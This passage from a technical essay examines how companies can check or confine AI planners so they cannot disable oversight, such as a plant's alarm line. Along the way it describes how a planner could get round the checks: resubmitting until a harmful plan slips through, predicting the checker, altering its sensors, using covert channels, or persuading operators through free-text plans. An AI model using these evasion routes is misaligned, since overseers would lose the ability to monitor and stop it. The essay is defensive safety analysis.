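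max over theories τ with weight at least δ · w of P(harm | π, τ)

Suppose that the checker currently has three theories about the alarm line's power:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance that the plan disables the line |
|---|---|---|
| The line has its own supply | 90% | 0.01% |
| It shares a circuit with capacity to spare | 8% | 1% |
| It shares a circuit close to its limit | 2% | 60% |

If the true theory started with a weight of at least 0.2 and the company wants 95% confidence, the cut-off is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The third theory's weight is above the cut-off, so the bound is 60% and the checker rejects the plan, even though the weighted average of 1.3% might look acceptable. If inspecting the wiring reduces the third theory's weight to 0.5%, the bound falls to 1%.

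Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses the same kind of worst case to choose its own actions, whereas this check uses it to judge another system's plan. The bound fails if the true theory isn't on the list, for instance if heat from the high setting disables the line and no listed theory includes that effect.

| Method | What it checks | When it checks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether the backup could still recover | While the machine runs | A trusted backup and a correct boundary for switching |
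| Shielding | Whether an action could make a violation unavoidable | In advance, for every modelled state | A model that allows every real outcome |
| Bayesian bound | The chance of harm under the worst plausible theory | For each plan | A list that contains the true theory |

### How much a check helps

Suppose the planner proposes 10,000 plans, of which 1% are harmful. The checker misses 5% of the harmful plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. It therefore accepts 5 harmful plans and 8,910 harmless ones.

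| | Harmful plans accepted | Harmless plans accepted | Harmful share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Check that misses 5% | 5 | 8,910 | 0.056% |
| Check that misses 60% | 60 | 8,910 | 0.67% |

The last row shows what happens if both models leave out some of the same things. For example, 58% of the harmful plans might do their damage through a circuit that neither model includes. If the checker misses all of these and 5% of the rest, it misses 60% overall. It still rejects 10% of the harmless plans, so the company loses as many harmless plans as before and gets much less protection.

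Even the better check produces mostly false alarms. It rejects 95 harmful plans and 990 harmless ones, or about ten harmless plans for every harmful one. If operators reviewing the rejections get used to false alarms and let through a random tenth of the rejected plans, the number of harmful plans that run rises from 5 to about 14.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Adding a second checker seems to be an easy way to catch more errors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of errors would together miss only 0.25%.

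In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. On average, a version failed about 700 times, and six versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

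Some parts of the problem were hard, and students who hadn't copied from one another still got them wrong on the same inputs. Some students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited precision.

A second checker can add almost no protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers both miss the same 4% of harmful plans, and each independently misses about 1% of the rest. Each checker alone misses about 5% of harmful plans, and the two together still miss about 4%.

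In a plant, the planning model and the checker's model can come to share an error in many ways. The engineers who write them may use the same wiring diagram, which leaves out a cable that someone added last year. If language models write both files, they may have learned the same false assumptions from the same text. Hiring another author or buying another program doesn't remove these shared sources. A different source of evidence is more likely to help, such as an electrician who traces the cables and measures the current without looking at the diagram.

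The company also needs to measure the checker's miss rate on harmful plans that the planner itself produces. A checker may catch 95% of the harmful plans that engineers invent for a test, because those plans exploit dangers the engineers know about. But the planner's harmful plans come from gaps in its model, and those are the gaps the checker's model is most likely to share.

### Searching until a plan passes

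Asking the planner for another plan after a checker rejects one can undo much of the checker's protection, even if the planner has no information about the checker and merely submits its next-best plan.

Suppose that for one task in a hundred, every plan that meets the production target also cuts the alarm line. For the other tasks, 1% of plans are harmful, as before. The checker has the same error rates, and its errors on different plans are independent. It therefore rejects about 11% of the plans for an ordinary task but 95% of those for a bad one. A long run of rejections suggests that the task is bad, in which case any plan that finally passes is one of the checker's mistakes:

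| Attempt on which the checker accepts a plan | Chance that the accepted plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| First | 0.11% |
| Second | 0.55% |
| Third | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 28% |
| Fifth | 77% |

If the planner may keep trying until something passes, every bad task ends with a harmful plan, and 10,000 tasks produce about 106 of them. A limit of two attempts reduces this to about 15, and the plant has to use its fallback for only about 1.2% of the ordinary tasks. So a company should limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejections as a reason to investigate the task. (If harmful plans also tend to score higher, as in the example of the 1,000 plans, the plans that reach the checker are worse to begin with.)

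A planner that could predict the checker's verdicts would be more dangerous because it could search directly for the highest-scoring plan that passes. On a bad task, it would find one of the 5% of harmful plans that the checker misses and submit it first, so there would be no run of rejections to warn anyone. If its model also included the checker's sensors, it might find a plan that changes their readings.

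The company can create much the same problem even if the planning model doesn't include the checker. If the company retrains the planner on accepted plans, the planner will tend to produce more plans that pass, including those that pass by mistake. Managers who keep whichever version of the checker causes the fewest delays will also tend to keep the most lenient one.

### A checker with no stake in the outcome

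Checking very ambitious plans may require an AI system about as capable as the planner, and the checker might have goals of its own. LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI, which is meant to have no goals. LawZero expects it to provide guardrails for AI agents and contribute to scientific research.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument for the safety of a system built around a predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor's training data separate claims from facts. An article that asserts X is recorded as its author having written X, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether X is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people's goals along with their words.

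Training also must not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Developers must not even choose between versions by comparing their errors after deployment. These rules would prevent the managers' habit of keeping the most convenient checker.

A guardrail uses the predictor to compare the chance of a harmful event H if the system releases an answer or takes an action with the chance if it holds back. It calculates

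Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | hold back), where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and holds back if Δ reaches a threshold α. An increase from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000 gives a Δ of about 1.1, but so does an increase from one in a million to three in a million. The rule therefore responds to how many times larger the risk becomes. Bengio and colleagues give two examples of H that match the concerns about planners: a loss of people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, and a concentration of resources above a stated limit.

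Small increases in risk can add up over many releases, so Bengio and colleagues treat the total risk over a whole deployment as a separate condition that someone must check or assume. The rule also works only where holding back is the cautious choice, which might not be true of a plant's cooling system.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of H too far:

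P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how far their answers depart from the ideal Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C limits how many times training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours such coordination. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

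The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which is a serious gap for the alarm line. An honest predictor with no data about the overloaded circuit may give the high setting a very low chance of cutting the line. That predictor would not count as dangerous, because the theorem defines harm by what the available data support rather than by what happens in the plant. The argument addresses the risk that a checker might deceive its users, but catching the wiring problem requires a better-informed checker.

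Scientist AI is still under development. The 2026 paper states what the training-data processing must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA donated computing resources in July to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

### Whether anyone can write the detailed model

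In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can provide strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data is very hard to obtain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describing one group of biological proposals as "wildly past the state of the art". He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

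Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes advocates for discussing closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but calling for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He would like to see a demonstration project. Another critic, who broadly agrees with him, asks how anybody could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it.

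Defenders reply that a model can be sound without being complete. For example, it may leave the exact temperature undetermined as long as it correctly predicts that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. A model can also omit fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The simulation had no certified limit on its error, so it shows only that a simplified model can be useful. Defenders also answer that a specification only has to describe the states to avoid in a particular setting, which is easier than describing everything people value.

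They also address the worry that an AI might hide a message in its plan. If the verifier requires a proof that only one solution meets the requirements, the AI can only submit that solution or decline, so it controls just one bit. But this limits only what the planner can communicate, not what the machinery does. Choosing the high setting takes one bit, and that is enough to cut the alarm line.

An advocate of formal verification who commented on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted most of Dickson's points but expected AI's growing mathematical ability to change the conclusion. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs, so verification should take much less work than in 2024. This answers only part of Dickson's objection, because a theorem prover can't deduce the route of an unrecorded cable. The critics are persuasive about human psychology and open-ended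 biology, but a single industrial plant is more promising because engineers can measure its circuits and design them to be easy to model.

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has moved towards domains in which models are easier to write. In 2024, it planned for its Safeguarded AI programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA intended this to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

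The programme had already dropped a project to train specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continues. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million of the programme's £59 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

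This change fits the critics' argument better than the original plan did. A programming language has exact rules, so the model used to verify a program can be much closer to complete than a model of a chemical plant. Ammann also cites a precedent, an American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

Proofs also make repeated search less dangerous. A checker that estimates risk may let a harmful plan through after enough attempts, but a correct proof checker rejects an invalid proof every time. Dalrymple expects such a checker to be much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The theorem can still specify the wrong thing or rest on a false assumption, for example that the alarm line has its own power supply. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates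 into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

### Monitoring the plan as it runs

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but argues that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Ammann's thesis includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model's predictions, and systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much as Simplex does.

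A monitor that uses the checker's more detailed model can check things that the planning model leaves out, such as the voltage on the alarm line. It can also send a test alarm every five minutes. If the high setting cuts the line at a random moment, the line will be dead for two and a half minutes on average before the monitor detects the fault and starts the fallback. That delay may be acceptable if the fallback restores the power, but not if the overload has burned out the line or if a leak can become dangerous within a minute.

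The monitor should have its own power supply and a separate connection to the fallback. If it shares the overloaded circuit, it will fail with the alarm and send no warning. Engineers can guard against this by having the monitor send a regular signal and starting the fallback whenever the signal stops.

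## Establishing that a plan cannot affect oversight

A company that checks plans one at a time risks a mistake with every plan. It would be better to establish causal confinement once, before the planner runs, by showing that no plan it can issue will affect oversight. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since the early 1970s, for programs that might leak secrets.

### The confinement problem

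Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to its owner. The program could write the data to a file for the owner to read later. It could also encode some of the data in the customer's bill, which the owner must also receive. Even a program that cannot write files or send messages can leak data by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, because another program can detect the pattern from how the computer slows down.

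Lampson called the file a storage channel, the bill a legitimate channel and the slowdown a covert channel, which is one that nobody intended to carry information. The plant's overloaded circuit resembles a covert channel because nobody meant the production setting to influence the alarm line.

Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program, would stop every leak, but Lampson considered it "quite impractical". He instead proposed confining any untrusted program that a confined program calls. Somebody then has to find and block every channel through the trusted programs, and he doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. If blocking a covert channel takes too many resources, the customer can limit how much information it carries. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels take few resources to close.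 According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson also noted that confinement is a constraint that others can impose on a program when it runs, rather than an intrinsic property. Causal confinement likewise depends on what people connect to the planner.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this kind of separation a formal definition, called noninterference. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it, one party does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For a planner and its operators, the condition is

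output( run(s₀, α), a ) = output( run(s₀, purge(α)), a )

for every sequence of actions α and every operator action a. Here run(s₀, α) is the state that the system reaches from its starting state s₀ after the actions in α, output is the result that the operator gets from a, and purge(α) is the same sequence with all the planner's actions deleted. Three lines are enough for an example:

1. Start: the alarm line has power.
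2. High (planner): production rises to 12 tonnes an hour, and the alarm line loses power.
3. Test (operator): the result is "rings" if the line has power and "silent" if it doesn't.

After the sequence "High, Test", the operators get "silent". Deleting the planner's action, "High", leaves only "Test", and the operators get "rings". The results differ, so the planner interferes with the operators. If "High" only raised production, no sequence of planner actions could change the result of a test, and noninterference would hold.

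Nobody has to try every sequence. A planner that chooses between two settings every hour has nearly 17 million possible plans a day, but a result called the unwinding theorem reduces the problem to single steps. An engineer first decides which states look the same to the operators, and then checks three conditions:

1. In states that look the same, each operator action gives the same result.
2. If two states look the same, they still look the same after any given action.
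3. No planner action changes how a state looks to the operators.

If all three hold, noninterference follows by induction for sequences of any length. The second condition catches delayed effects. Suppose the high setting drains a backup battery, and the alarm switches to that battery every Sunday. On Saturday, an alarm test gives the same result whether the battery is full or empty. If the engineer treats the full and empty states as looking the same, the second condition fails on Sunday, and if the engineer treats them as different, the high setting violates the third.

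This definition takes doing nothing as the default. For a plant that needs cooling, an engineer would replace the planner's actions with the usual manual schedule instead of deleting them. The definition also counts every effect, however small or unlikely. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean warns that treating causes properly in such models is "very tricky" and requires programs to count as explicit inputs. For a planner, the whole plan would be such an input.

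### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and when it runs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a version of noninterference for it. If someone configures seL4 to divide a computer into partitions, information can pass between partitions only where the configuration allows it. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel, and a computer checked each step. It took about 51 person-months, on top of 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code meets its specification.

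Murray and colleagues present their result as a guarantee of secrecy, but it also protects oversight. Suppose a planner and the plant's alarm software run in separate partitions. If nothing in the planner's partition can change what the alarm software reads, the planner can't affect that software through any channel the proof covers. The proof allows for malicious programs that work together and know all the kernel's code, so a more capable planner does not weaken the guarantee while the proof's assumptions hold.

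The work uncovered channels that surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program could find out whether another partition still held a reference. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every such reference to be kept where no partition can reach it.

The proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code are correct. It also assumes that no device writes directly to memory and that partitions can't communicate through external devices. Most importantly, it leaves out timing. Programs on one processor share caches, which are small, fast memories, so one program can slow another by changing what the caches hold. The delay matters for secrecy because it reveals something about the first program, and it could also harm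 oversight by making an alarm late.

Closing the timing channels requires hardware that can divide up or clear everything programs share. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an evaluation which found that ordinary processors could not clear some of this shared state, although a research processor now has the necessary features. Slides for Sison's September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), show that the proof for timing is still in progress. One way of passing data between partitions without a timing leak adds about 19–34% overhead for each page of memory.

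Murray and colleagues also warned that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers (internal storage slots) and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still hold despite an obvious leak. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a similar fault on some Arm processors, where one program could overwrite a register value belonging to another. The release also fixed a fault that let a program with enough permissions crash the system. Both faults affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that the faulty code is correct. Such a crash would stop any alarm software on the same computer without making the theorem false.

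In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that the proof of confidentiality had been extended to 64-bit Arm processors. A later release fixed faults in code outside the proofs, including some that Anthropic had reported. The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", since they cover only the channels in the model.

### Separate safety systems

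A kernel can isolate two programs from each other, but both will stop if the computer they share loses power. Process plants therefore often have two automatic systems. The control system keeps production at the chosen settings, and the safety system shuts the plant down if, say, a pressure passes its limit. In a fully separate design, the safety system has its own sensors, logic, power supply and shut-off valves, and the valves close if they lose power. The emergency stop button cuts power to the machinery through its own wiring. Once someone presses it, a pump won't start even if a planner sends the control system a setting to run it.

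The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for such systems, IEC 61511, includes requirements for preventing failures with a common cause. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists fewer shared failures among the reasons for separating safety systems from control systems. It also notes that older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, whereas integrated designs are increasingly common. These designs use techniques such as separate processors and different software within a connected system, so showing that the safety and control functions are separate again requires an argument about software.

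Two systems in separate cabinets can still fail together. The same faulty program may run in both, or one technician may miscalibrate both sets of sensors. A fire can destroy both cabinets if they share a room. To reduce this risk, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends diverse technology, physical separation, and independent utilities, maintenance and testing.

Suppose the control system and the safety system are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If 5% of each system's failures come from a shared power supply, both are down about 0.06% of the time, six times as often. Engineers estimate such figures from ordinary operation, but a planner may choose settings that nobody has used before. If one of those settings overloads the shared supply, both systems fail every time the planner chooses it.

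The control system may still need readings from the safety system. A one-way link, with a transmitter at the safety system's end and only a receiver at the control system's end, can supply them without letting the control system send anything back. If the planner uses these readings, its model will contain information about the safety system, so representational confinement is lost even though causal confinement remains.

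### An ignorant planner and an informed prover

All these methods require a description of what they protect. The noninterference theorem requires a definition of what the operators see, and an engineer needs a drawing of the stop circuit to show that it is separate. The original planning model does not include the alarm line, so the proof requires a fuller model that covers everything relevant to the property being proved, as Dalrymple and colleagues require.

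As with plan checking, the planner doesn't need that model. A separate prover, which may be an engineer or a program, works with the wiring diagrams, the stop circuit and the alarm. The prover's job includes tracing the alarm's power supply, which the engineer who describes production has little reason to do. If the prover shows that every available setting is harmless, it never has to judge individual plans, so the planner can't keep submitting plans until a harmful one passes by mistake.

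Information can still reach the planner through the restrictions that the prover recommends. If engineers permanently remove the high setting, its absence is constant and so carries no information about the alarm's current state. But if they allow the high setting only while technicians are on site to watch the alarm line, the planner can infer from the list of available settings when the technicians are there. A fixed restriction reduces production more but doesn't give the planner this information.

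A correct proof can become outdated if someone changes the equipment it covers, even if the planner stays the same. For example, an electrician could invalidate the proof by connecting the alarm to a different socket. The company therefore needs to repeat the relevant part of the proof after every such change.

### Bounds on named variables

A useful plan has to change something. Higher production uses more power, heats the building and gives technicians more to do, so nobody can prove that it leaves the world around the operators unchanged. A more realistic claim sets a limit on a named variable for a stated period:

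max over π of P( X exceeds x at any time during T | do(π) ) ≤ ε

For example, X might be the delay before an alarm reaches the operators, with x = 10 seconds, T = the next three months and ε = 0.001. π stands for everything the planner orders during those three months, so the limit covers the total risk from all its plans.

Such a bound may need only a simple model. Suppose the alarm equipment works up to 50 °C and stands in the same room as the machinery. A limiter keeps the machinery's power below 120 kilowatts, whatever the plan. Fans move 10 kilograms of outside air through the room every second, and a kilogram of air needs about 1 kilojoule to warm by one degree. If the outside air never exceeds 35 °C and mixes well in the room, then once the temperature has settled it is at most

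35 + 120 / (10 × 1) = 47 °C

The calculation covers every plan without predicting what any plan will do, but it depends on the fans. If the planner can halve their speed to save electricity, the limit rises to 59 °C. The company must then either take the fans out of the planner's control or cap the machinery at 75 kilowatts, which would greatly reduce production. Dust also gradually clogs the filters, and once the airflow falls below 8 kilograms a second, the calculation no longer guarantees a maximum of 50 °C. The stated period of the claim should end before then.

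Supporters of formal guarantees argue that engineers could likewise prove that an AI system never tampers with a certain sensor without considering most of what the system knows. A critic replies that engineers can already check such simple cases with ordinary tools, and that harder cases would need a world model about as capable as the AI. The temperature bound supports both sides, since it is useful but any heating engineer could have calculated it. It remains valid even if a much better planner replaces the old one, which is an advantage for oversight. But it covers only overheating, so the company would need separate arguments for vibration, power cuts and anything else that could stop the alarm.

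### People who read and carry out plans

The calculation about air also leaves out the people who work with the plans. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call an untrusted program only if that program is also confined. An operator who carries out a plan is like the called program, but a company can't confine an operator in the same way. The operator might move the alarm's power cable to make room for a machine the plan requires, even if the planner has no connection to the cable.

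Lampson suggested restricting the form of the bill so that it can carry only a few bits, and a company can restrict plans in the same way. A plan that picks one of two settings for each hour of the day carries 24 bits, whereas a page of free text can carry thousands and may include an argument for switching off the alarm. The restricted form leaves little room for persuasion, and engineers can test both settings. But it does not limit how operators carry out a setting, so they also need rules about which equipment they may move.

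Putting a reviewer between the planner and the plant does not remove the human channel. Rushby's version of noninterference can require that the planner affect the plant only through the reviewer, just as a secure network may require messages to pass through an encryption device. But he treats the correct behavior of the intermediary as a separate problem. A proof that every plan goes through the reviewer is therefore no evidence that the reviewer will notice a dangerous plan.

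People also react to results. After six months of high production without an accident, a manager may halve the number of operators on the night shift. The alarm still works, but nobody may be free to answer it. A model of the plant's circuits can't rule this out. The company could fix the minimum number of operators in advance and forbid managers to lower it because of good production figures. A proof about oversight could then assume that minimum, and someone would have to check the assumption against the staff rota.
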